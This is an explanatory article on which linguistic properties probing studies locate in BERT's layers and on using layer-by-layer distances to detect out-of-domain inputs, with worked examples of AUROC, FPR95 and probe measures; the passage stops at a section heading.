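# What each layer of BERT represents, and how layer-by-layer distances detect unusual inputs

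## BERT's layers and the problem of unusual inputs

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns a text into lists of numbers, which other programs use to classify the text or search for it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced it at Google in *BERT* (2018). It is an encoder, a model that uses the words on both sides of each position at once, whereas the decoders that write text in chatbots use only the earlier words. Encoders are still widely used for tasks that don't require generating text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which compares the two designs, reports that BERT's base version was downloaded 90 million times in March 2025.

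BERT processes text in stages called layers, each of which produces a complete new set of numbers representing the text. Researchers have found that different linguistic properties are easiest to recover from different layers. This finding suggests that a system could detect unusual inputs by comparing each new text, at every layer instead of only the last, with the texts it normally handles. Going from the finding to this method requires several assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

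### From text to layers

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a special token, [CLS], in front of every input and a separator token at the end. Each token then gets a vector, which is the sum of three learned vectors for the token itself, its position, and which of two text segments it belongs to. These vectors make up layer 0, the embedding layer. This layer doesn't use context, so "bank" contributes the same token vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

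Twelve more layers follow in BERT-base, and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer uses self-attention to update every token's vector with information from the other tokens. It computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. Each layer of BERT-base does this 12 times in parallel, then combines the results and passes them through a small feed-forward network. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies of BERT, also points to the skip connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output. Layer 7 therefore holds the vectors of layer 6 plus a change, after some rescaling. Neighbouring layers should overlap, so a distance measured at one may largely repeat the distance at the next.

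A layer representation is the set of vectors the model produces for an input's tokens at a given layer. Each vector has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. The sentence "my dog is hairy" becomes six tokens, including two special ones, so BERT-base produces 4,608 numbers for it at each layer and just under 60,000 across layers 0 to 12. These are easy to access with the Hugging Face software library, whose documentation, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Hidden states embedding tensors*, lists one output for the embeddings and one for each layer.

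BERT's training consisted mostly of filling gaps in text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15 percent of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model had to predict each original token from the final vector at its position. They replaced 80 percent of the chosen tokens with a mask token and 10 percent with a random token, which could turn "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is apple", and left the other 10 percent unchanged. Nothing in the input marks a random word as random, so the model needs a usable vector for every token, not only the masked ones. In a second task, the model used the [CLS] vector to predict whether two passages had followed each other in the source. The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia with no labels for grammar or topic, so anything the layers represent about either is a by-product of these two tasks.

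In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed the training. They dropped the next-sentence task, drew a new random mask each time a passage came up, and used 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16. They also enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 fragments. RoBERTa-base has the same 12 layers of 768 numbers as BERT-base, so any differences in how their layers behave come from the training or the vocabulary, not the depth of the network.

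### One vector for a whole text

Long texts have more tokens than short ones, so a comparison between texts needs a single vector per layer. There are two usual choices. One is the [CLS] vector, and the other is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors of the layer. (RoBERTa's counterpart to [CLS] is a start-of-text token, as *DefSent* (2021) explains.)

The [CLS] vector is the conventional choice for classification, but Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until further training has adapted it. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) correlated people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences were with the similarity of the sentences' vectors from BERT's output layer. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, mean pooling averaged 54.81 over seven test sets and the [CLS] vector averaged 29.19. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older type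 that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored higher than both, at 61.32. These tests measured similarity of meaning, so the ranking may not hold for distance to normal text.

Mean pooling can also hide the difference between normal and unusual texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy case in two dimensions. Every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No unusual token is near a normal one, but the average for every text is about (0, 0), so distances between averages can't separate the two groups.

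BERT can be used frozen or fine-tuned. A frozen model stays as pre-training left it and supplies vectors to other programs, while fine-tuning continues the training on a particular task or domain and changes the layers. In the original BERT paper, Devlin and colleagues compared the two on finding names in news text, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed names and false ones. Fine-tuned BERT-base reached 96.4. With the model frozen, they trained a separate classifier on its vectors. Of the single layers tested, the second-to-last did best at 95.6, ahead of the last layer at 94.9 and layer 0 at 91.0. Placing the last four layers side by side gave 96.1, better than the 95.5 from a weighted sum of all twelve.

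### Detecting the unusual from normal texts alone

A system that answers banking questions will eventually get a question about something else, such as football. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) assume that the designer has only a collection of normal texts, with no labels and no examples of unusual texts. A new text is in-domain if it comes from the distribution that produced the collection, and out-of-domain (OOD) otherwise. Their method turns the distances from all layers into one short feature vector. The detector computes an anomaly score *I*(*u*) for the new text *u* and accepts the text if *I*(*u*) ≤ *ε*. The designer sets the threshold *ε* so that a chosen share of normal texts, often 95 percent, is accepted.

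If the normal texts have labels, one could train a classifier on them and treat low confidence as a warning. Xu and colleagues don't use this method because many applications, such as summarization, have no classes to label. With examples of unusual texts, one could train a detector directly. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) does something similar with a large collection of stand-in outliers and reports clear gains. However, Hofmann and colleagues point out that such stand-ins rarely represent the full range of outliers that appear later.

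Xu and colleagues test two situations. In the first, the normal texts are film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and the unusual ones come from four other collections, including one of image captions such as "a trailer drives down a red brick road". The second uses CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built it to test the detection of unusual requests and describe it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Its normal requests cover 150 intents in ten domains, including banking (such as moving money between accounts) and travel (such as asking about a visa). The unusual ones, such as "how are my sports teams doing", fit none of these intents. The 15,000 reference texts in this situation are very mixed, and the unusual requests have the same length and tone as the normal ones,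 whereas image captions differ from film reviews in almost every way.

"Unusual" can mean either improbable or from a different source. Hofmann and colleagues count a text as out-of-distribution when its probability under the normal distribution falls below some small value. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ask whether the input came from a different source. A film review in rhyming couplets is improbable but comes from the right source, while a bland sentence from another source may look ordinary. A distance can indicate that a text is improbable, but it helps identify a different source only to the extent that texts from that source are also improbable.

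### How to grade a detector

The small example below illustrates two numbers that recur in this literature. Its ten requests are adapted from examples in Xu and colleagues' paper, and the scores are invented.

| Request | Type | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Move money from savings to checking | normal | 1.0 |
| How to ask for vacation | normal | 1.4 |
| A good way to make chicken soup | normal | 1.9 |
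| Which oil is best for chicken | unusual | 2.0 |
| Whether South Africa requires a visa | normal | 2.3 |
| Who sells a certain brand of paper plates | unusual | 3.2 |
| How to solve a simple equation | unusual | 3.8 |
| Whether three-day-old rice is safe | normal | 4.1 |
| The extended zip code of an address | unusual | 4.6 |
| How a sports team is doing | unusual | 5.5 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unusual input scores higher than a random normal one. Pairing each of the five unusual requests with each of the five normal ones gives 25 pairs, and a tie would count as half a pair. Four pairs are in the wrong order, because the chicken oil request scores below the visa and rice requests, and the plates and equation requests each score below the rice request. The other 21 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84 percent.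 Random guessing gives 50 percent.

FPR95 (false positive rate at 95 percent true positives) measures errors at a single threshold. Papers differ on which class is positive, so the same detector can get different scores on the same data. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold to accept 95 percent of normal inputs and report the share of unusual inputs that are also accepted. With only five normal requests, the detector must accept all five, which puts the threshold at 4.1. Three of the five unusual requests then pass, so FPR95 is 60 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues instead set the threshold to catch 95 percent of unusual inputs and report the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm. Here the detector must flag everything from 2.0 upwards, including the normal requests about the visa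 and the rice, so FPR95 is 40 percent.

A single odd input also affects the two versions differently. If the rice question had scored 2.4 instead of 4.1, AUROC would rise to 92, the first FPR95 would drop from 60 to 20, and the second would stay at 40. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC but a poor error rate. In one experiment by Hofmann and colleagues on a news summarizer, a standard distance detector had an AUROC of 86.4 for detecting articles from another collection, yet the threshold that accepted 95 percent of normal articles also accepted 64 percent of those from the other collection.

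Neither number reflects how rare unusual inputs are. If one text in a thousand is unusual, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal texts produces about 50 false alarms for every unusual text detected.

### The argument for watching every layer

The case for measuring distance at all layers has four premises.

1. Different layers carry different linguistic properties.
2. Unusual inputs are unusual in different properties.
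3. An input that is unusual in some property lies far from normal inputs in the layers that carry that property.
4. Nobody knows in advance which property it will be.

By this argument, a detector should use all the layers. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument in their introduction, noting that some unusual inputs merely contain a few unknown words while others differ in syntax or meaning.

To support premise 1, researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict a linguistic property from a frozen model's vectors, one layer at a time. Probe accuracy has to peak at different layers for different properties, and the differences have to be larger than chance variation between runs. The accuracy also has to come from information already in the layer's vectors, since a powerful enough probe might learn to compute the property itself.

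Ordinary test sets can hardly establish Premise 2, even though it sounds obvious. A caption differs from a film review in vocabulary, topic, sentence form and attitude, so when a detector separates the two, we can't tell which difference it responded to. Better evidence would come from texts changed in only one way, such as by scrambling the word order but keeping the same words, along with a record of which kinds of unusual input real systems receive.

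The argument depends most on premise 3, which links what a probe can detect to what a distance can detect. A probe can sometimes detect a property that a distance mostly misses. Suppose a layer's 768 numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unusual property shifts one of them by 3. A probe that looks at that number can tell shifted from unshifted texts about 93 percent of the time. But the squared distance from the centre averages 768 for normal texts, with a standard deviation of about 39, and the shift raises that average by only 9. Using that distance to detect shifted texts would give an AUROC of roughly 56 percent.

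Li and colleagues found the same problem in real image classifiers. When they restricted the distance to the directions that best separated normal from unusual images, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unusual images. They also describe a worse case, in which the network never learned the relevant difference. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a distance on its features detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7. BERT is probably less exposed to this second problem, because predicting words depends on far more distinctions than sorting pictures into three classes does. The first problem comes from geometry and could affect any long vector. Premise 3 should therefore be tested directly by changing one property of a text, measuring the distance at every layer, and checking whether it grows most at the layers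 where probes find that property.

Premise 4 is true almost by definition when only normal texts are available. But if one layer were best, or nearly best, at detecting every kind of unusual text, a designer could use that layer and ignore the rest. The premise matters only if the best layer changes from one test set to another and the designer can't tell from the normal texts which it will be.

Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion still needs a direct comparison, because each extra layer can add false alarms. Twelve detectors that each flag 5 percent of normal texts would together flag 46 percent of them if their errors were independent. Overlap between layers lowers that figure, but it also limits how much each added layer can contribute. A combined score has to catch more unusual inputs than the best single layer while flagging the same share of normal texts.

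## Which linguistic properties can be read from which layer

Most of what researchers know about the contents of BERT's layers comes from studies from 2019 and 2020 on the original BERT-base and BERT-large. They are the evidence for the argument's first premise, that different layers carry different linguistic properties. Here, a layer "carries" a property if a probe, given only that layer's frozen vectors, predicts the property well in sentences it wasn't trained on.

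### What a probe measures

To probe for part of speech, a researcher needs sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. BERT processes the sentences, and the researcher stores each word's vector *h* from one layer. The simplest probe, a linear one, computes a score *w*·*h* + *b* for each label, where *w* is a list of 768 weights and *b* is a constant, and predicts the label with the highest score. The researcher trains these weights, measures accuracy on new sentences, and repeats the procedure for every other layer.

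Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used linear probes because such limited classifiers can only find information that is easy to extract. Larger probes find more. On ELMo, a model that preceded BERT, their linear probe scored 29 out of 100 at spotting grammatical errors, while a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored 47. A low score can therefore mean that the layer lacks the information, or only that the probe can't extract it.

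### Three ways to locate a property

The most direct measure is single-layer accuracy, where the researcher trains one probe per layer and finds the layer whose probe is most accurate. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) instead used two measures, the centre of gravity and the expected layer, which they computed from probes that read several layers at once.

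For the centre of gravity, the probe receives a weighted sum of a token's vectors from all layers:

*m* = *γ* × [*s*(0)·*h*(0) + *s*(1)·*h*(1) + … + *s*(*L*)·*h*(*L*)]

Here *h*(*k*) is the token's vector at layer *k*, *L* is the number of the last layer, and *γ* is a scaling factor. The mixing weights *s*(*k*) are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts a number *a*(*k*) for each layer, and the softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

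*s*(*k*) = exp *a*(*k*) / [exp *a*(0) + … + exp *a*(*L*)]

The probe learns a separate set of weights for each property. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

centre of gravity = 0·*s*(0) + 1·*s*(1) + 2·*s*(2) + … + *L*·*s*(*L*)

The expected layer comes from cumulative scoring, which uses a series of probes. One probe sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all the layers. If Score(*k*) is the score of the probe that sees layers 0 to *k*, adding layer *k* brings a gain of Δ(*k*) = Score(*k*) − Score(*k* − 1). The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

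expected layer = [1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + *L*·Δ(*L*)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*L*)]

The denominator equals Score(*L*) − Score(0), so anything the probe can already predict from layer 0 doesn't count.

The numbers below are for an invented model with four layers above the embedding layer.

| Layer | Accuracy of this layer alone | Mixing weight | Accuracy of layers 0 to this one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
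| 0 | 70 | 0.05 | 70 | – |
| 1 | 82 | 0.10 | 84 | 14 |
| 2 | 86 | 0.20 | 88 | 4 |
| 3 | 88 | 0.40 | 90 | 2 |
| 4 | 85 | 0.25 | 90 | 0 |

Single-layer accuracy peaks at layer 3. The centre of gravity is 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.7. The expected layer is (1 × 14 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 1.4.

These answers differ because the measures capture different things. A probe that reads a single layer does best on layer 3. Cumulative scoring credits each layer only for what it adds to the layers before it, and layer 1 already accounts for 14 of the 20 points gained over layer 0. The centre of gravity depends on which layers the probe weights most heavily when it has access to all of them, and these may be the layers that help with the last few hard examples.

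The centre of gravity can also be misleading. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 of BERT-large give a value of 12, so a result near 12 could mean that a property is concentrated in the middle layers or that it is not concentrated in any particular layers. The weights also depend on vector length, because a layer whose vectors are a tenth as long needs ten times the weight to contribute as much. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) reports this problem in XLNet, a related model whose embedding layer has much shorter vectors than its other layers. BERT's vectors are about equally long at every layer, so this distorts its weights less.

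The expected layer has a different weakness, which is that negative gains pull it down. Rogers and colleagues point out that adding some layers, usually ones near the top, lowered the score in five of the eight tasks Tenney's group used.

### From part of speech to coreference

Tenney and colleagues applied both measures to BERT-large. In each of their eight tasks, a probe has to label one or two stretches of a sentence from their vectors. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand," the part-of-speech probe should label "brand" a noun, the constituent probe should label "is a global brand" a verb phrase, and the entity probe should label "Disney" an organization. The coreference probe should link "it" to "Disney." The dependency task covers grammatical relations between two words, such as subject and predicate, and semantic role labelling covers who did what to whom.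 The semantic proto-role task covers finer properties of a participant, such as whether it was aware of the event. The relation task covers relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect.

From lower to higher layers, the order of the tasks was part of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing systems ran these steps in the same order, as separate programs that each used the output of the one before. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network.

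The two measures agreed much less about depth. Most of the gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Easy examples probably explain much of this gap. At layer 0, before the model has used any context, the probe got 89 percent of part-of-speech tags right, because most words nearly always have the same tag. A few layers of context resolve most of the remaining cases, leaving a small number of hard ones for the layers above. The best layers for monitoring syntax in BERT-large therefore differ considerably depending on which measure is used.

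The order is also an average, and individual sentences can break it. In one of Tenney's examples, a baseball player "smoked Toronto in the playoffs". Probes at the lower layers label Toronto as a place. Higher up, after the semantic-role probe has identified Toronto as the one beaten, the entity label changes to an organization, meaning the team. In another example, "China Today" blacks out a CNN interview. The early probes treat "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. Later ones treat "China Today" as a proper name, then as an organization, and then as the one that blacked out the interview. Even part of speech, supposedly the earliest step, stays unsettled for many layers in this sentence. The probes only show at which layer each answer became readable, so they can't prove that one decision caused the next.

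### Ten properties of whole sentences

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) trained probes on the [CLS] vector at each of BERT-base's 12 layers, using ten tasks that it grouped as surface, syntactic or semantic. The table lists the best layer for each task and every layer that scored within one point of it.

| Task | Group | Best layer | Accuracy | Layers within one point | Accuracy at layer 12 |
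|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 2–3 | 69.5 |
| Which word from a list occurs | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 4–5 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 2, 5, 6 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 6–9 | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 9–12 | 86.4 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 5–12 | 89.5 |
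| Subject singular or plural | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 6–10 | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 4–9 | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 11–12 | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 9–10 | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarized BERT's layers as representing surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their results support the claim about surface features well, since the probe for sentence length loses almost 27 points between layer 3 and layer 12. The claim about semantics is weaker, and Rogers and colleagues call it surprising, since only one of the five semantic tasks peaks at the last layer. Subject number, another of the semantic tasks, peaks at layer 6, below the word-swap task, which is classed as syntactic. Part of the problem is that tense and number are labeled semantic,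 though English usually marks them in the form of a word, so a probe could read them without much information about meaning.

Three of the tasks resemble detecting unusual text. The probe has to detect whether a normal sentence has been damaged by swapping two words, replacing a word at random or swapping two clauses. All three kinds of damage are easiest to detect at layer 9 or above. Similarly, the linear probes of Liu and colleagues found grammatical errors most easily at layer 11 of BERT-base. However, these probes were trained on labelled examples of damage, which a detector built only from normal texts doesn't have.

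The table also shows roughly how much accuracy a designer would lose by reading only one layer. Layer 6 is the safest choice, because it comes within 8 points of the best accuracy on all ten tasks. Layer 12, the usual default, falls 27 points below the best on sentence length and 21 below on word content. So if single-layer accuracy were all that mattered, one well-chosen middle layer would give most of the benefit of using every layer, except for properties best read from layers near either end.

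Some of the pattern in the lowest layers comes from using the [CLS] vector. At layer 0 this vector is identical for every text, because its token, position and segment are always the same, so it can only gain information about a sentence through attention. The probe for word content reaches only 24.9 at layer 1, then 65.0 at layer 2. The other tokens' vectors contain the words from the start, so mean pooling would probably give a different curve for the lowest layers.

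Jawahar and colleagues also ran the probes on a BERT with random weights. Accuracy was far lower on most tasks, so much of the probes' accuracy on trained BERT comes from training. The exception was sentence length, which the probe predicted with about 91 percent accuracy at layer 12 of the random network, compared with 69.5 percent for trained BERT. Training seems to make the upper layers worse at preserving length. Subtracting the random network's scores also changes which layer is best for some tasks, from 6 to 9 for subject number and from 7 to 1 for object number.

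### From word position to sentence structure

Surface information includes word order, which BERT receives only once, as the position vector added at layer 0. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained probes to pick out the word at each position from second to ninth in a sentence. On BERT-base, the probes' accuracy was almost perfect at layers 1 to 3 but dropped sharply from layer 4, especially for later words.

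Information about sentence structure becomes readable at about the same point. Lin and colleagues trained a probe to identify the main auxiliary, the helping verb of the main clause, from one word's vector at a time. In the training sentences, such as "the cat will sleep", the main auxiliary was always the first auxiliary, so the probe could have learned simply to pick the first one. That rule fails on the test sentences, such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", where it picks "can" instead of "will". The probe was still almost perfect on these sentences at layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base.

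A similar test for the subject of the sentence gave less consistent results. In "the queen bee can sting", the probe on BERT-base's later layers correctly chose "bee" over "queen". It did badly on "the queen's bee can sting", perhaps because the token "'s" can also be a shortened verb. BERT-large did worse than chance even on the compound nouns, which Lin and colleagues couldn't explain. Results from one construction are therefore weak evidence about which layers represent syntax in general.

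Jawahar and colleagues used a different method. They tried to rebuild each layer's [CLS] vector by combining word vectors according to a rule for each word's place in the sentence. At layers 1 to 4, the error was smallest when the rule counted places from the left or the right. From layer 5 upwards, it was smallest when the rule used the word's place in the syntax tree. Rogers and colleagues caution that the differences in error are very small, but the switch occurs close to where Lin's probes lose word position.

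Which layer seems to represent a structural property best also depends on how hard the examples are. In the phrase "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". Jawahar and colleagues call nouns like "cabinet" attractors, and they measured how well a probe on the verb's masked position predicts singular or plural. With no attractor, every layer scores between 90 and 96. With one, layer 1 falls to 40, worse than guessing, while layer 8 scores 76. With four, the best layer is 9, which scores only 49. Testing agreement only on simple sentences would therefore miss the advantage of layers 8 and 9 on harder ones.

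Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole syntax trees. Such a tree links each word to the word it depends on. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates this with "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" stands right beside "was" in the sentence but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away. Hewitt and Manning asked whether a single linear transformation, a matrix *B*, could turn distances between BERT's vectors into distances in the tree. For words *i* and *j* with vectors *h*(*i*) and *h*(*j*), their probe computes the squared distance:

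*d*²(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*))‖²

Training fits a single matrix *B* for all sentences so that *d*² comes as close as possible to the number of links between the two words, averaged over all word pairs. To rebuild a sentence's tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all its words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, then counted how many links matched the human annotation.

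The method got 79.8 percent of the links right at layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5 percent at layer 15 of BERT-large. Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9 percent. A stronger baseline, which passes ELMo's context-free word vectors through a network with random weights, gets 59.8 percent. The method's scores on BERT therefore depend on more than word identities and some mixing of context. Rogers and colleagues report that the method works best on layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large.

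This is strong evidence that the middle layers contain syntax. But the tree appears only after the transformation by *B*, and giving *B* more than 64 to 128 dimensions didn't improve the results further. Hewitt and Manning used parsed sentences to find *B*, which a detector built from unlabelled normal texts doesn't have. A detector that measures distance without this transformation could therefore miss a text's strange syntax at layer 7.

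### Where the studies disagree

The studies disagree most clearly about part of speech. Tenney and colleagues placed it in lower layers than their other seven tasks, but Liu and colleagues predicted it most accurately from the middle of the network. Their linear probes on BERT-base were most accurate at layer 6 on one collection of sentences and layer 8 on another. On BERT-large, they were most accurate at layers 13 to 15.

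Much of this conflict comes from the choice of measure. On Liu's first collection, accuracy in BERT-base rises from 90.0 at layer 0 to 93.8 at layer 1, 95.8 at layer 2 and 96.9 at layer 6. Layers 1 and 2 account for more than four fifths of the improvement. If we use the best accuracy so far as the cumulative score, the formula for the expected layer gives 1.8, even though accuracy peaks at layer 6. This is only an approximation, because a real cumulative probe would also gain from combining layers. The peak is also very flat, and every layer from 4 to 10 is within half a point of it.

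Phrases are harder to assign to a layer because two studies found opposite trends. Jawahar and colleagues took 3,500 stretches of text, most of them labelled phrases, and built a vector for each from its first and last tokens. They sorted the vectors into ten clusters by distance alone and compared the clusters with the phrase types. The match, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 8. Liu and colleagues used the same collection of labelled phrases, but their probe predicted phrase labels word by word. Its score rose from 75.6 at layer 1 to a peak of 92.6 at layer 7.

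The tasks differ somewhat, since Jawahar's method starts from known phrase boundaries and Liu's probe has to find them. But both results could be right. At layer 1, phrase type may be one of the main ways the vectors differ, so plain distance reflects it. By layer 7, phrase type may be easier for a trained probe to extract, while plain distance mostly reflects larger differences of other kinds. If so, the clustering result is a better guide than the probe to which layer a distance-based detector should use.

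For simple properties, the largest mixing weights aren't always in the lower layers either. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) examined grammatical word forms in multilingual BERT and found that the learned weights were almost equal across all 13 layers. In the 50 tasks with the least even weights, the higher layers had larger weights.

The order in which the properties peak is more consistent than the exact layers where they peak. In Liu's results for BERT-base, part of speech peaks first at layer 6, followed by phrases at 7, types of grammatical dependency at 8, entities at 9 and coreference at 11. The corresponding layers in BERT-large are 13, 14, 16, 17 and 21. This order is close to the one found by Tenney and colleagues, who used different probes and a different measure. However, parts of the order depend on tiny differences. In BERT-base, for example, coreference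 accuracy only ranges from 74.9 to 76.9 across all the layers.

Liu and colleagues also trained probes on a weighted mix of all layers. In BERT-base, the mix beat the best single layer in 14 of their 21 comparisons, but never by more than one point. The choice of a single layer can matter much more. In BERT-large, part-of-speech accuracy falls from a peak of 96.7 to 92.6 at layer 24, which is lower than at layer 2. Rogers and colleagues attribute the decline near the top to the last layers specializing in predicting masked words.

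The table below compares the main findings, which researchers obtained from BERT in 2019 and 2020. Later work has questioned both the probes and how far the order extends to other models.

| Property | Where it is easiest to read | Measure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word position | layers 1–3 of 12 | single-layer accuracy | Lin and colleagues |
| Sentence length | layers 2–3 of 12 | single-layer accuracy, [CLS] vector | Jawahar and colleagues |
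| Part of speech | lowest of eight tasks in BERT-large | expected layer and centre of gravity | Tenney and colleagues |
| Part of speech | layers 6–8 of 12, 13–15 of 24 | single-layer accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
| Phrases | layer 1 of 12 | clustering by distance | Jawahar and colleagues |
| Phrases | layer 7 of 12, 14 of 24 | single-layer accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
| Syntax trees | layers 6–9 of 12, 14–19 of 24 | structural probe | Hewitt and Manning |
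| Coreference | above syntax, entities and semantic roles in BERT-large | expected layer and centre of gravity | Tenney and colleagues |
| Coreference | layer 11 of 12, 21 of 24 | single-layer accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
| Randomly replaced word | layer 12 of 12 | single-layer accuracy, [CLS] vector | Jawahar and colleagues |

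## Whether the layer order is real and whether the model uses it

The probing studies from 2019 and 2020 have drawn three main objections. The probes may have learned the tasks themselves, BERT may not use the information they extract, and the order of the properties may depend on how researchers measure it. All three challenge the view that BERT works as a pipeline, handling grammar first and meaning later. But a detector depends on a much weaker claim, so an objection can refute the pipeline view without refuting premise 1.

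### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe that predicts part of speech well may have found grammatical information in the layer, or it may have only identified each word and memorized, for example, that "the" is a determiner. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorize.

For each real task they made a control task with the same possible labels. In the part-of-speech version, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary. "Cat" might then count as an adverb in every sentence, and "ran" as a determiner. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

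selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task, but it could memorize almost any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered the control score to 80.6 and the real-task score by only 0.1 points.

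Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The table gives the linear probe's results for ELMo's two contextual layers and for an untrained network that starts from the same word vectors.

| Source of the vectors | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

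Layer 1 has the highest accuracy. Layer 2 is barely more accurate than the untrained network, but it is clearly the most selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there. They describe layer 2 as more selective in every comparison, but in their own results, the simpler of two probes had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2 when the task was to link each word to its grammatical head.

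The same correction for memorization would probably lower the scores of BERT's bottom layers most, because probes already get most part-of-speech tags right at layer 0 using little more than word identity. This might move part of speech to higher layers, closer to phrases and grammatical relations, and make the order of these properties less clear.

Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words, so the task poorly imitates a linguistic one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong answer. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier on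 the model's vectors, scored 74.5 on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real part-of-speech tags. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The random labels depend on word identity, which the model's vectors contain, so a high control score may come from the vectors rather than the probe.

Voita and Titov (2020) offer an alternative to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorizes thousands of words needs a long description, so it scores worse even if its accuracy is high. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard check.

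Structural probes, which look for whole syntax trees, can rely on a different shortcut: how close words are in the sentence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on BERT-large and two larger decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes were more likely to link two words that were close together, whether or not grammar linked them. In simple sentences such as "the mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For links ten levels down in the tree, the trained probe did no better than plain distances between the model's vectors. Overall, though, the probe found grammatical links far more accurately than plain distances did, so proximity can't explain all of its success.

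For detecting unusual text, the memorization objection partly supports premise 1. The control scores in the table fall from 71.2 to 65.2 between ELMo's two layers because word identity becomes harder to read. This complicates attempts to locate grammar, but a detector has to pick up unusual words as well as unusual grammar, so it could use differences in how easily word identity can be read from each layer.

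### Whether BERT uses what a probe can read

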